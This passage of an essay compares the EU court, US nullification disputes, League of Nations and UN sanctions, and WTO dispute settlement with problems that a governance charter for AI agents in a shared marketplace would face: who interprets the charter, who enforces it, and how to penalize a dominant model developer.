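The European court has refused to give world trade law the force it gave the Community's treaty. In *Portugal v Council* (1999), it held that judges generally cannot use World Trade Organization agreements to review the validity of European laws. Those agreements let members negotiate over a breach, for instance by offering compensation, and the EU's main trading partners did not let their own courts enforce them. If European judges alone enforced them, the EU would lose bargaining room that its partners kept. The Costa judgment had rested partly on reciprocity, which was missing in this case.

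The Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, shows that copying the European court's procedure is not enough. Its members modeled their tribunal on that court, including references from national judges and rules that applied directly in national law. Laurence Helfer, Karen Alter and Florencia Guerzovich found in *Islands of Effective International Adjudication* (2009) that the great majority of the tribunal's rulings concerned intellectual property. The tribunal was effective in that field, where companies had valuable trademarks and patents to defend and the national agencies that registered them had come to follow its rulings routinely. In other fields, few people brought cases, and governments often ignored the common rules.

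### Who could apply a charter for agents?

A charter gains force when institutions inside each member apply it at the request of people who benefit from its rules. For AI agents, the closest counterparts to national courts are the services that already carry out agents' actions, including payment systems, message gateways, and tool servers, which are programs that let agents do things like search a database or place an order.

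Suppose company A's agents exceed the limit of 1,000 queries an hour in the shared marketplace and slow it down for company B. B could take the marketplace's records to the payment system that A uses. If A argues that retries of failed queries do not count, the payment system could refer the question to the charter's interpreting body, and then hold A's marketplace payments until A complies. To refuse, A would have to give up a service it needs for the rest of its business.

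The limit suits this treatment because it is as precise as Article 12. A duty to "treat other agents fairly" would need more detail before a payment system could apply it. If the charter told each operator to set up a fund for injured customers and A never did, those customers would have no fund to claim from. The remedy would then have to resemble Francovich, with A paying the people it had harmed. Agents also cannot wait 16.7 months for an answer, so the service would have to apply its own reading at once and correct it later if the interpreting body disagreed.

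The comparison is weakest on independence. Italy paid its judges but could not tell them how to decide, while A can configure a gateway on its own servers however it likes. A has less control over an outside payment system, but it can switch to a competitor that does not enforce the charter, and Italy could not replace its courts so easily. To prevent such switching, the major services would have to adopt the charter together, or the marketplace would have to admit only agents that use services bound by it.

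## Who decides what the charter means when a member disagrees?

Under supremacy, the center's law prevails over a member's law, but only where the charter gave the center power to act. Someone must have the last word, meaning the final authority to decide where that power ends. If the center has it, the center judges the limits on its own power, and those limits may prove weak. If each member has it, a member can escape any rule by reading it differently, so the charter binds nobody.

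The US Constitution made federal law supreme but did not specify who would settle a disagreement between a state and the federal government over what the Constitution meant. The states and the federal government argued about this from the 1790s until the Civil War.

### Virginia and Kentucky, 1798

In 1798, during an undeclared naval war with France, Congress passed the Alien and Sedition Acts. They let the president deport foreigners he considered dangerous and made it a crime to criticize him or Congress. Prosecutors charged dozens of people, mostly newspaper editors who supported Thomas Jefferson's party. The party had little hope of relief in the courts because every federal judge was a rival Federalist, according to *Kentucky and Virginia Resolutions*, an account from Monticello, the museum at Jefferson's home. Jefferson, then vice president, and James Madison secretly drafted resolutions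 for the legislatures of Kentucky and Virginia.

Thomas Jefferson and James Madison argued that the Constitution was a compact, or contract, among the states. In his draft for Kentucky, which appears in the Jack Miller Center's *Virginia and Kentucky Resolutions*, Jefferson reasoned that parties to a compact with no common judge must each judge violations for themselves. Making the federal government the final judge of its own powers would make "its discretion, and not the Constitution, the measure of its powers". His remedy was nullification, in which a state declares a federal law void within its borders. Kentucky's legislature cut the word "nullification" in 1798 and restored it a year later. Madison's text for Virginia was vaguer and called on the states to "interpose" against dangerous abuses of power.

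None of the other fourteen states supported the claim. Teaching American History's *Response to the Virginia Resolutions* notes that even Tennessee and Georgia, which opposed the Acts, did not endorse interposition. Rhode Island warned, in a reply included in *Counter-Resolutions of Other States* (1799), that if legislatures disagreed about a law, each could defend its opinion only by "the strength of its own arm". Massachusetts replied that the people had given such questions to the courts, and that states unhappy with the result could propose amendments.

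An election ended the dispute before any court had ruled on it. Jefferson won the presidency in 1800, and the Sedition Act expired the following March.

### The Supreme Court claims the last word

Virginia's highest court refused to carry out a US Supreme Court decision in a dispute over land. Lord Fairfax had left a large Virginia estate to a nephew who was a British subject. Virginia treated the inheritance as invalid and granted part of the land to David Hunter in 1789. In 1813 the Supreme Court held that treaties with Britain protected the nephew's title. As the Federal Judicial Center's *Martin v. Hunter's Lessee* explains, the Virginia judges held that each government had its own highest court and neither was above the other.

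Justice Joseph Story answered the judges of Virginia's highest court in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Martin v. Hunter's Lessee* (1816). He reasoned that the right to make the final decision "must rest somewhere" and that anyone who held it could abuse it. He added that without one court to review the others, the same treaty might mean different things in different states. The Supreme Court then bypassed the Virginia judges by affirming the local trial court's original judgment, so it did not need them to change their minds.

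Story's argument about uniformity shows why a union needs a single final interpreter, but not why the central government should appoint it. In 1809 Pennsylvania complained that the Constitution provided no impartial tribunal for disputes between the states and the federal government. Levy points out in *Martin v. Hunter's Lessee* that Virginia defended the Supreme Court in 1810. He also finds the ruling circular, because a court can settle a conflict between two governments only if both accept its jurisdiction, and Virginia denied that the Court had jurisdiction.

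Three years later the Court used its authority to uphold a broad reading of federal power. Maryland had taxed the banknotes of the Second Bank of the United States, which Congress had created, and sued a cashier, James McCulloch, for $110 when he refused to pay. The state argued that the federal government got its powers from the states, which remained the true sovereigns. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall replied that the people had ratified the Constitution in special conventions and the state governments could not have vetoed it. He ruled that Congress could create a bank, although the Constitution doesn't mention one, because Congress could choose any appropriate means of carrying out the powers the Constitution gave it. He also ruled that Maryland could not tax the bank.

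Madison also thought the bank was constitutional, but according to Teaching American History's *McCulloch v. Maryland*, he believed Marshall's reasoning left no practical limit on what Congress could do. This was the danger Jefferson had described in 1798.

Ohio ignored the ruling. It had taxed each of the bank's branches $50,000, and its agent seized $100,000 from one of them despite a federal court order. The bank sued the state's officials personally. In 1824 the Supreme Court upheld an order to repay the money, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Osborn v. Bank of the United States* (2020) recounts. The Court could act on individual officials, so it did not have to coerce Ohio as a state.

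### South Carolina nullifies a tariff

The most serious test before the Civil War concerned import duties. Congress raised them in 1828 to protect American manufacturers, most of them in the North. South Carolina's planters sold their cotton to British mills and feared that Britain would tax it in return. Writing anonymously for the state's legislature, Vice President John C. Calhoun argued that Congress could tax imports only to raise revenue, not to protect industries, and that a state convention could nullify a law that went beyond Congress's powers. Otherwise, he reasoned, a minority of states would have no protection from a majority that controlled Congress.

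Calhoun limited each state's power to judge the Constitution by letting the other states override a nullification through a constitutional amendment, which required three quarters of the states. With 24 states in the union, that meant 18, so any seven could make a nullification stand. Madison objected in an 1830 letter to Edward Everett that this would let seven states dictate the Constitution's meaning to seventeen others with an equal right to interpret it. He also denied that the Virginia Resolutions had been meant to block a federal law, which Monticello considers somewhat disingenuous.

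In November 1832 a South Carolina convention voted 136 to 26 to nullify the tariffs of 1828 and 1832, effective February 1, 1833. The ordinance, reproduced in Union College's *South Carolina Ordinance of Nullification*, sought to keep the question away from the Supreme Court by banning appeals to it and copies of the case records. State officials, and jurors in any case about the ordinance, had to swear to enforce it. If the federal government used force, the state would leave the union.

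Besides opposing the tariff, some nullifiers feared that Congress would eventually legislate against slavery and wanted a state veto in place before it did, according to the Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Nullification Crisis*.

In a proclamation, President Andrew Jackson called nullification "incompatible with the existence of the Union" (quoted in Finkelman, *Jackson's Proclamation to the People of South Carolina*). He asked Congress for authority to collect the duties by military force. No other state supported South Carolina's leaders, and in January they suspended the nullification while Congress debated. Senator Henry Clay arranged a compromise, and in March 1833 Congress passed both the Force Act, which gave Jackson the authority he wanted, and a tariff that gradually lowered the duties. The Force Act also let customs officers move lawsuits against them from state to federal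 courts, where South Carolina's jury oath would not apply.

South Carolina's convention withdrew its nullification of the tariffs and then nullified the Force Act, though there was no longer anything for the act to enforce. A teaching text from Oxford University Press (2013) concludes that the state succeeded in moving the country toward free trade, but that nullification had little support afterwards. The compromise settled the tariff dispute but left both sides free to keep their views on who had the final say over what the Constitution meant.

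### Wisconsin makes the same claim

Twenty years later Wisconsin, an antislavery state, adopted much of South Carolina's position. In 1854 a crowd in Milwaukee freed Joshua Glover from jail. Glover had escaped from slavery in Missouri, and federal officers arrested Sherman Booth, a newspaper editor, for helping him. Wisconsin's highest court ordered Booth's release, held that the federal Fugitive Slave Act was unconstitutional, and later told its clerk not to send the case record to the U.S. Supreme Court.

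In *Ableman v. Booth*, the US Supreme Court held that state courts could not order the release of federal prisoners. The Federal Judicial Center treats the ruling as a counterpart to *Martin*. Wisconsin's legislature responded in 1859 with resolutions that borrowed the language of Kentucky's and called the judgment void. South Carolina now took the other side, and when it left the union in 1860, it listed the northern states' defiance of the Fugitive Slave Act among its reasons.

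States with opposing politics claimed the final say over what the Constitution meant when they were losing at the federal level, and tended to defend federal authority when it served them. The Supreme Court had given its legal answer by 1816, but in Levy's view the Confederate surrender at Appomattox in 1865 ultimately settled the matter.

### Germany accepts European law on conditions

The EU treaties give the Court of Justice in Luxembourg the task of interpreting them. But several national constitutional courts hold that EU law applies in their countries only because their own constitutions allow it, so they claim the power to decide how far that permission extends.

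Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set out its first condition in 1974, in a decision known as *Solange I*, after the German for "as long as". The court said it would review European measures against German fundamental rights as long as European law had no comparable list of rights. The European Court of Justice then developed its own protection of rights. In *Solange II* (1986), the German court found this protection sufficient and stopped such reviews for as long as the protection lasted. Neither court gave up its claim to the final say, but they avoided open conflict, and people across the Community gained stronger rights.

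From 1993 the German court also claimed the power to reject European measures that went beyond the powers Germany had transferred (*ultra vires*). In 2010 it limited this power to obvious and serious breaches and promised to let the European court rule first.

In May 2020, Germany's constitutional court declared a judgment of the European Court of Justice *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, and not binding in Germany. The European Central Bank had bought more than €2 trillion of government bonds under a program that the European court upheld in that 2018 judgment. The German judges held that the European court had not properly examined whether the program's economic side effects, such as those on savers, were proportionate to its aims. They ruled that Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part unless the European Central Bank showed within three months that the purchases were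 proportionate.

The European Central Bank released documents explaining its reasoning, the German government and parliament said they were satisfied, and the purchases continued. The European Commission began proceedings against Germany in 2021 but dropped them that December, after the government affirmed the primacy of EU law and promised to do what it could to prevent a repeat. But a government cannot tell an independent court how to rule, and the German court has kept its power of review. In 2022 it examined the EU's pandemic borrowing and found no obvious breach.

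### Poland rejects the European court's rulings

The Polish conflict was about changes the Law and Justice government made after 2015 to how Poland appointed and disciplined judges. The European court ruled that national courts must be able to check whether a judicial appointment was lawful, and it ordered Poland to suspend a disciplinary chamber for judges. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal rejected the order in July 2021. In October it decided K 3/21, a case the prime minister had brought, and held that parts of the EU treaties, as the European court interpreted them, conflicted with the Polish constitution.

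Supporters of the tribunal argue that Poland never transferred control over the structure of its courts. They also argue, as does the Brussels Signal article *Top Polish lawyer warns EU court seizes power over Constitutional Tribunal* (2025), that the European court exceeded its powers first and the tribunal was only responding. This is the compact argument of 1798 applied to the EU. But an adviser to the European court called the Polish rulings an "unprecedented revolt".

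The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Poland on December 18, 2025, in case C-448/23. According to its press release, *Rule of law* (2025), national courts cannot decide the limits of the EU's powers, because doing so requires interpreting EU law, which only the EU's courts can do with final effect. A national court that has doubts must send the Court of Justice a question. The judges also rejected an argument based on Poland's constitutional identity, because Poland had freely accepted the EU's shared values when it joined.

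The other finding was that the Constitutional Tribunal is not an independent and impartial court. In December 2015 parliament elected three judges to seats that the previous parliament had already filled. A year later the tribunal nominated candidates for its presidency at a meeting where eight of the fourteen judges present refused to vote.

The judgment obliges Poland to comply, and the Commission can return to court to seek fines if it doesn't. But the European court cannot appoint new Polish judges. A pro-EU coalition had taken power in 2023, and by the time of the judgment the dispute had become a domestic one. According to Polskie Radio, the tribunal had declared cuts to its own budget unconstitutional, and its judges had reportedly gone unpaid for months. A former Law and Justice prime minister called the ruling a "usurpation", according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional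 tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025).

The European court's first finding would also apply to a court whose independence nobody doubts, so it contradicts the German court's position too, although the German judges have used their power far more sparingly.

### Can a union do without a final judge?

Some scholars think the contradiction is tolerable, or even useful. Neil MacCormick, a Scottish legal philosopher, argued in the 1990s that there is no single legal answer to which court is supreme. The European court is final under EU law, the German court is final under German law, and neither legal system derives all its authority from the other. This view is called constitutional pluralism.

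In 2003, the Portuguese legal scholar Miguel Poiares Maduro developed constitutional pluralism, the view that neither national courts nor the EU's court has the final say, into guidance for judges. He argued that each court should fit its decisions into European law as a whole and give reasons that courts in every other member state could also use. A German judge who wants to reject a European measure would have to accept the same argument from a Polish or Italian judge. The *Solange* decisions are the best evidence that this can work, because the German court's objection led to a remedy that benefited everyone.

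Kelemen and Pech, in *The Uses and Abuses of Constitutional Pluralism*, argue that well-meaning scholars created a theory that suits autocrats. They describe how the governments of Hungary and Poland used pluralism and constitutional identity to consolidate their power. They want to replace pluralism with a more traditional view of the authority of EU law. Poland's prime minister praised the German ruling of 2020 as one of the most important in the EU's history.

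Pluralists can answer that their theory requires courts to cooperate in good faith, so a court captured by a government is breaking the theory's rules. That is a fair reading of Maduro, but someone must still decide which courts are acting in good faith. If the European court decides, it has the last word after all.

Giving one court the last word does not resolve Madison's worry about *McCulloch*, because the center's judges may keep enlarging its powers. Changing who sits on the court could help. After the 2020 ruling, Joseph Weiler and Daniel Sarmiento proposed a special chamber, drawn equally from European and national judges, to hear disputes over the limits of EU power. Its members would not all owe their positions to one side, so it would be close to the impartial tribunal that Pennsylvania had wanted.

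The UN Charter does not name a final interpreter. Its drafters expected each UN body to interpret the parts that concerned its own work, and accepted that an interpretation would not be binding unless members generally accepted it. In the early 1960s, France and the Soviet Union refused to pay for peacekeeping missions they considered unlawful. The International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that the costs were proper expenses of the organization, but both countries still refused to pay.

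Leaving open who had the final say on a charter's meaning helped founders reach agreement, but it only postponed the conflict. Naming a final interpreter is not enough either, because its rulings need support that the charter's text can't provide. The European court relied on national judges to apply its rulings, and it had the most trouble where a government had changed who those judges were.

### When an operator disagrees with the adjudicator

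Suppose the shared marketplace's charter names an adjudicator, which rules that retries of failed queries count toward the limit of 1,000 an hour. Company A reads the clause differently, but it can accept the ruling as a mistake by a body entitled to decide. The adjudicator might also demand to inspect the code that makes A's agents retry, and A might reply that the charter never gave the adjudicator that power. This dispute is harder because the adjudicator would be ruling on the limits of its own authority.

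If the adjudicator always wins such disputes, it could gradually take control of how operators run their agents. If A can always refuse, companies B and C can too, and the limit will mean something different for each of them. The German court's 2010 rules suggest a compromise in which A could refuse a ruling only if it obviously and seriously exceeded the adjudicator's powers, and only after raising its objection with the adjudicator. Maduro's approach would also require A to give reasons that it would accept from B and C. A panel of adjudicators and people chosen by the operators could then decide whether the objection met that standard.

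The charter also has to settle whose reading applies while a dispute is pending. The German court gave the European Central Bank three months, in which A's agents could send more than two million queries even at the permitted rate. If the marketplace's gateway counts the queries, it can apply the adjudicator's reading immediately, and any delay disadvantages A. If A's own software counts them, A can keep using its own reading until the case ends.

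A charter needs to set out how adjudicators are appointed as carefully as it sets out their powers. If the marketplace alone chose them, A would have good reason to doubt their independence, but if every operator had a veto, any one of them could keep the seats empty. The WTO's appeal court stopped working in 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. A charter could avoid this by keeping adjudicators in office until their successors arrive, and by having an outside body fill any seat that the members leave vacant.

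## Why did the League of Nations' sanctions fail, and has the United Nations done better?

A ruling against a member has little effect unless someone enforces it. The League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War set up in 1920 to prevent another, had no army or police. Its charter, the Covenant, relied on members to punish any member that went to war illegally. The main penalty was economic sanctions, cuts in trade and finance meant to make a government change its conduct.

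### How an automatic penalty became optional

The Covenant allowed some wars, but it required members to first take serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and then wait three months after the outcome before fighting. Article 16, which appears in the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, automatically treated a member that went to war in breach of these rules as having committed an act of war against all the others. The other members undertook to cut off all trade, finance and personal contact with it immediately, and to stop people in non-member countries from dealing with it. These economic measures needed no vote. For military action, the Council could only recommend what forces each member should contribute.

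Members soon had second thoughts. Sweden warned that if a small state joined a blockade of a great power, the great power might occupy it to protect its own trade. Members also disagreed about who should decide whether a breach had occurred. *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, a law review article from the mid-1920s, describes the 1921 debate, in which Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia wanted the Council alone to decide, while the Dutch delegate, with British support, wanted each state to judge for itself.

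The Dutch view prevailed in the League's resolutions of October 4, 1921 (reprinted in the Evening Post's *Economic Sanctions*, 1935), which made it "the duty of each member" to decide whether a breach had occurred. The Council would give an opinion, suggest a starting date and recommend a joint plan, and sanctions could begin mildly and become stricter. A member that found a breach still had to act, but it could avoid acting by deciding that no breach had occurred. The League adopted these rules as a stopgap until members ratified amendments to Article 16, but the main amendments never took effect, so the rules were still in use in 1935.

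The threat of sanctions could still work against a weak state. When Yugoslav troops entered Albania in 1921, Britain's prime minister asked the Council to meet and agree on measures under Article 16, and Yugoslavia withdrew.

Japan was a much harder case. In September 1931 Japanese officers blew up a stretch of railway in Manchuria, in northeastern China, and blamed Chinese troops as a pretext for occupying the region. Neither country declared war, which made it easier for members to avoid finding that Japan had "resorted to war", the condition for Article 16. The League sent a commission of inquiry, which reported a year later, after Japan had set up a puppet state. In February 1933 the League's Assembly condemned the occupation by 42 votes to 1. Japan then announced that it would leave the League, which never imposed sanctions.

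### Sanctions against Italy

Italy invaded Ethiopia, another League member, on October 3, 1935. This time the members quickly found that Italy had breached the League's Covenant. TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* gives the vote as 50 to 1, with three abstentions.

The sanctions began on November 18. Members stopped selling arms to Italy, stopped lending to its government and companies, and banned imports of Italian goods. They also banned exports to Italy of certain war materials that came mainly from League members. The export ban did not cover oil, coal, pig iron or steel. Winston Churchill later complained that it did cover aluminium, almost the only metal Italy produced in surplus.

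The sanctions did reduce trade. A League report of April 1936, summarized in the Poverty Bay Herald's *Effects of Sanctions* (1936), found that Italy's trade had roughly halved and that the states applying sanctions had lost an average of 44% of their normal exports to Italy. Hansard (1936) records that Britain's exports to Italy from December to June fell 92% from a year earlier, from £6,181,000 to £482,000, although the trade minister said they had been declining before the sanctions. Germany, which had left the League, sold more to Italy, as did Austria and Hungary, two members that refused to take part, according to the Manawatu Standard's *Sanctions Policy* (1936).

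*Collective failure* (Strang, 2024) estimates that the ban on Italian goods needed about a year to exhaust Italy's foreign currency. *Sanctions and Security* (Baer, 1973) argues that members had reason to expect limited sanctions to work over time, but Ethiopia collapsed first. Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital on May 5, 1936, less than six months after the sanctions began. On July 4 the League decided to end them.

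### Why the League left out oil and the Suez Canal

Italy imported nearly all its oil, so an oil embargo looked like a quicker way to stop its army. The League discussed one in November 1935 but put off the decision. Samuel Hoare, Britain's foreign secretary, and Pierre Laval, France's prime minister, then drafted a peace plan that would have rewarded Italy. According to Time's *The League Wallop*, Ethiopia would have given up about 60,000 square miles in exchange for a corridor to the sea of about 3,000. It would also have reserved another 160,000 for Italian settlement and influence. According to a US State Department telegram, the League would postpone the oil decision due on December 12 if Mussolini accepted the plan as a basis for talks.

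The plan leaked to the French press, public anger forced Hoare to resign, and Ethiopia rejected the plan. A League committee still postponed the oil embargo indefinitely, as the newspaper report *Oil Embargo* (1935) recounts. In a speech recorded in Hansard (1935), Hoare defended himself by arguing that Italy would have treated an oil embargo as an act of war. He said Britain would have won such a war, but the League would probably have broken up if Italy had attacked Britain and the other powers had held back.

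In February 1936 a committee of experts concluded that an oil embargo by League members would work only if the United States, which had never joined, limited its oil exports to Italy to their normal level. Otherwise the embargo would only make oil harder and more expensive for Italy to get. The United States produced two thirds of the world's oil, and Strang notes that its shipments to Italy rose fivefold during the crisis. President Roosevelt had no legal power to stop them.

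Historians disagree about whether an oil embargo would have worked. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that it would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. Ristuccia doubts this in the working paper *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, because the League's experts put Italy's stocks at 700,000 tonnes or more, while the war used at most 30,000 a month. Those stocks could have supplied the army alone for almost two years. Ristuccia concludes that an embargo on crude oil would have failed without American help. The published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2006), finds that Italy was vulnerable to an embargo that also covered residuals, the heavy products left over from refining.

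Closing the Suez Canal would have been more direct, because Italy's troops and supplies passed through it. An 1888 convention guaranteed passage to all ships in peace and war, but *Can Suez Canal Be Closed?*, a newspaper report from before the invasion, notes that many lawyers thought the Covenant overrode older treaties that conflicted with it. The head of the canal company, quoted in *Always Open*, said that closing it by force would be an act of war. Britain's naval leaders thought closure would defeat Italy, but the government did not want to fight and left the canal open.

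### What caused the failure?

League members could each decide whether a breach had occurred. That freedom explains more about the League's failure over Manchuria than its failure over Ethiopia in 1935, when almost all members found a breach within days. Over Ethiopia, it mattered more that members could choose which sanctions to impose and delay those whose consequences they feared.

Most members accepted real trade losses, but they would not accept the risk of war, which fell mainly on Britain because it had the largest fleet in the area. This made punishing Italy a free-rider problem, in which each member preferred that another country do the fighting.

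States outside the League could weaken an oil embargo much more than they could weaken the ban on Italian goods. In October 1935, *Efficacy of Trade Ban* reported a forecast that countries not taking part could absorb less than a third of Italy's exports. But a single country outside the League could supply all the oil Italy needed. Even the prospect of an embargo made selling oil to Italy more attractive. Ristuccia's figures show that Italian oil prices rose by 41% between June and November 1935.

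Britain and France also wanted Italy's help against Nazi Germany, so they tried to punish it without losing its support. Ristuccia argues that they ended up with the worst outcome, a ruined League and an Italy allied with Germany. They could have closed the Suez Canal to Italy without the United States, but they kept it open. This is the best evidence that wanting Italy's help and fearing war influenced them more than American oil did.

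Ethiopia's emperor, Haile Selassie, told the League's Assembly in June 1936 that the Covenant did not need reform, because promises have no value if those who made them lack the will to keep them. Many historians agree, and most of them blame Britain. Smith's *Great Britain and the Abyssinian Crisis, 1935-1936* disputes Britain's blame, arguing that the League would probably have imposed no sanctions without Britain's reluctant lead. E-International Relations' *The Manchurian and Abyssinian Crises and the Failure of Collective Security* argues that the Covenant's text was itself weak.

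The effects of a charter's text and of its members' will are hard to separate, because the text can change how much a member stands to lose by acting. Under Article 16, members promised to share the losses from sanctions and help one another resist retaliation, but the article did not specify how much help each owed. Hoare could not be sure who would fight beside Britain. Britain might have been bolder if other members had firmly committed ships and troops, though it would still have had its other aims.

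### What the UN Charter changed

The United Nations Charter of 1945 moved the decision on whether a breach had occurred from individual members to a Security Council, which now has fifteen seats. Under Chapter VII, the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order members to cut trade, finance and communications, or it can authorize military force. Members agree in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, so they no longer have a right to rely on their own judgment of whether there was a breach.

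In return, the strongest states got a veto. A Security Council decision on sanctions or force needs nine votes and fails if China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States votes against it. Smaller states objected at the founding conference, but the great powers said there would be no organization without the veto. They also argued that using force against one of them would mean another world war. The League's Council had not counted the votes of the parties to a dispute when it voted on its settlement reports. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain on proposals for peaceful settlement, but not on measures under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself.

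The drafters also tried to settle in advance who would supply troops. Article 43 required members to sign agreements that placed specified forces at the Council's disposal. In 1947 the permanent members' military staffs could not agree on the terms. The Soviet Union wanted all five to contribute equal forces, while the others wanted to allow different but comparable contributions. They also disagreed about bases. No member has signed such an agreement, so although the Council can order every member to stop trading with an aggressor, it depends on members to volunteer troops.

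The system worked much as intended after Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990. Four days later the Council imposed an almost complete trade embargo, by 13 votes to none. Iraq's neighbors closed its oil pipelines, warships stopped its tankers, and by December the embargo had cut off about 97% of its exports. The embargo also cost other countries a lot, and 21 of them asked for help under Article 50, which lets members consult the Council about losses from sanctions. Iraq still did not leave, and in November the Council authorized members to use "all necessary means". An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out in early 1991.

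The United Nations had several advantages in 1990 that the League had lacked in 1935. Nearly every country took part, no permanent member wanted to protect Iraq, and the United States was willing to fight.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, eleven Security Council members voted for a resolution condemning the invasion, but Russia vetoed it. The General Assembly, where every state has a vote and none has a veto, voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, but it cannot impose binding sanctions. The United States, the European Union and their allies imposed their own sanctions, while China and India, which had no obligation to join them, bought large amounts of Russian oil. The sanctions resembled the League's 1935 sanctions on Italy in that they were voluntary and some large trading partners did not take part.

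### How often do sanctions work?

The best-known estimate comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1990), in which Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott examined 115 cases since 1914 and counted 40 successes, or about 35%. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target met the demands, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success.

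In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the same 40 cases and accepted only five as successes, about 4% of all the sanctions cases studied. He found that force, or the threat of it, had settled 18 of the others. In eight the target had never conceded, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were too unclear to judge. Elliott replied that Pape's standard was too strict because it gave sanctions no credit when they worked together with military pressure.

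Much of this disagreement is about what sanctions are supposed to do. Pape's figure is more useful for judging whether they can replace war, and Hufbauer and colleagues' for judging whether they help alongside other measures. Both counts probably understate the value of threats, because states that expect severe sanctions may give in before anyone imposes them. The states that are actually sanctioned therefore tend to be the most stubborn.

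### Snapback reverses the veto

A veto protects whatever arrangement is already in place. It can stop the Council from imposing sanctions, but it can also stop the Council from lifting sanctions that have no end date. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Council was to lift its sanctions, and Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto their return if Iran broke the deal. The deal's negotiators solved this problem by using the veto's protection of existing arrangements.

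Resolution 2231 therefore made the sanctions' return the default, a design known as snapback. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

The design left room for argument about which states could start the process of restoring sanctions. The United States tried in 2020, two years after it had quit the deal, and most Council members replied that it had lost the right. France, Britain and Germany started the process in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four of the nine votes it needed, and the sanctions returned in late September.

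Russia and China did not accept the result. They held that the process was invalid and that the matter ended when Resolution 2231 expired on October 18, 2025. In June 2026, a group of Western and Arab states was still urging all UN members to apply the sanctions (Arab News, *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile*, 2026). By September, the UN committee that oversees the sanctions was paralyzed, according to Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026).

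The sanctions on Iran were also supposed to bring back an independent panel of experts to report violations. The Security Council never appointed the panel because appointments require consensus (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). On September 17, 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although eleven members voted for it. Two weeks later, the United States was seeking a new multilateral monitoring body (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

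Snapback therefore prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. Monitoring them was still subject to a veto, and snapback could not make Russia or China enforce measures they considered void.

### The largest developers

The League's members promised to punish aggressors, but doing so would also hurt the members themselves, and they could easily avoid it. A charter for AI agents could have the same flaw if it relied on its members to punish a developer whose models many of them depend on.

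Suppose 35 of the 50 agents in the shared marketplace run on one developer's models. The charter requires developers to disclose security flaws, but this developer hides one. Suspending its models would punish it, but the operators would lose most of their agents and the marketplace would lose most of its fees. If each operator may decide whether to stop using the models, each has a reason to wait for the others or to doubt that the developer broke the rule. A rival marketplace outside the charter could also accept the agents, much as American companies sold oil to Italy.

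The developer might refuse to join unless it can veto penalties against itself. If the other members agree, it joins and the charter can bind the smaller developers, but nobody can penalize the member that could do the most damage. If they refuse, it may stay out, as the United States stayed out of the League.

A snapback clause offers a compromise. The developer would agree on joining that a penalty takes effect a fixed time after a complaint unless the members vote to cancel it, so the developer's veto could not stop the penalty. The charter would also have to specify in advance who may complain, who monitors compliance and who pays the monitors. Otherwise, the developer could block those steps, as Russia and China did.

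Even if the marketplace's gateway applied the penalty automatically, members could still vote to cancel it if it hurt them too much. They would be less likely to cancel a fee or a lower query limit for the developer's models than a suspension that shut down 35 agents.

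## Can a charter rely on members to penalize each other, as the WTO does?

The League and the United Nations asked every member to help punish a rule-breaker, including members that the breach had not harmed. The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members accept limits on tariffs, subsidies and other trade barriers, leaves the penalty to the member harmed by the breach. That member already has a reason to act, so free-riding is less of a problem. The WTO decides who broke the rules and how large the penalty may be, and the injured member then imposes it by raising its own trade barriers against the offender.

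### How a dispute runs

Brazil's 2026 case against the United States shows the first steps of a dispute. The United States had put an extra 25% duty on most Brazilian products, and another of 12.5% after an investigation into forced labor. Every dispute starts with consultations, which can last up to 60 days, and more than half of all disputes have ended without going further, according to a WTO brochure. Brazil and the United States met on September 25 but did not agree. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that Brazil asked for a panel, usually three trade experts, on November 24, and the United States objected. According to the WTO's guide to the procedure, an accused member can block a panel only once. If Brazil asks again, the panel goes ahead unless every member, including Brazil, opposes it.

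The panel then reports on whether the measures break the agreements. *WTO Dispute Settlement Process*, a flow chart from Austria's chamber of commerce (WKO), puts the usual limit at nine months from the panel's creation to the adoption of its report, or twelve with an appeal. Many cases take longer. Either side may appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven people, three of whom hear each case. A ruling becomes binding when the Dispute Settlement Body, where every member has a seat, adopts it.

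The weak point of GATT, the 1947 trade agreement that preceded the WTO, was that adopting a ruling required a consensus, so the loser could block it. Since 1995, a ruling has taken effect unless there is a consensus to reject it, a rule called reverse consensus. *The WTO Dispute Settlement Process*, from epravo.cz, points out that a member that wants to stop a ruling therefore has to persuade all the others, including the opponent that just won.

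| Decision | Who could block it for most of GATT's history? | Who can block it at the WTO? |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a panel | Any member, including the accused | The accused, once |
| Adopting a ruling | Any member, including the loser | Only all members together |
| Authorizing retaliation | Any member, including the target | Only all members together |
| Appointing appeal judges | GATT had no appeal court | Any member |

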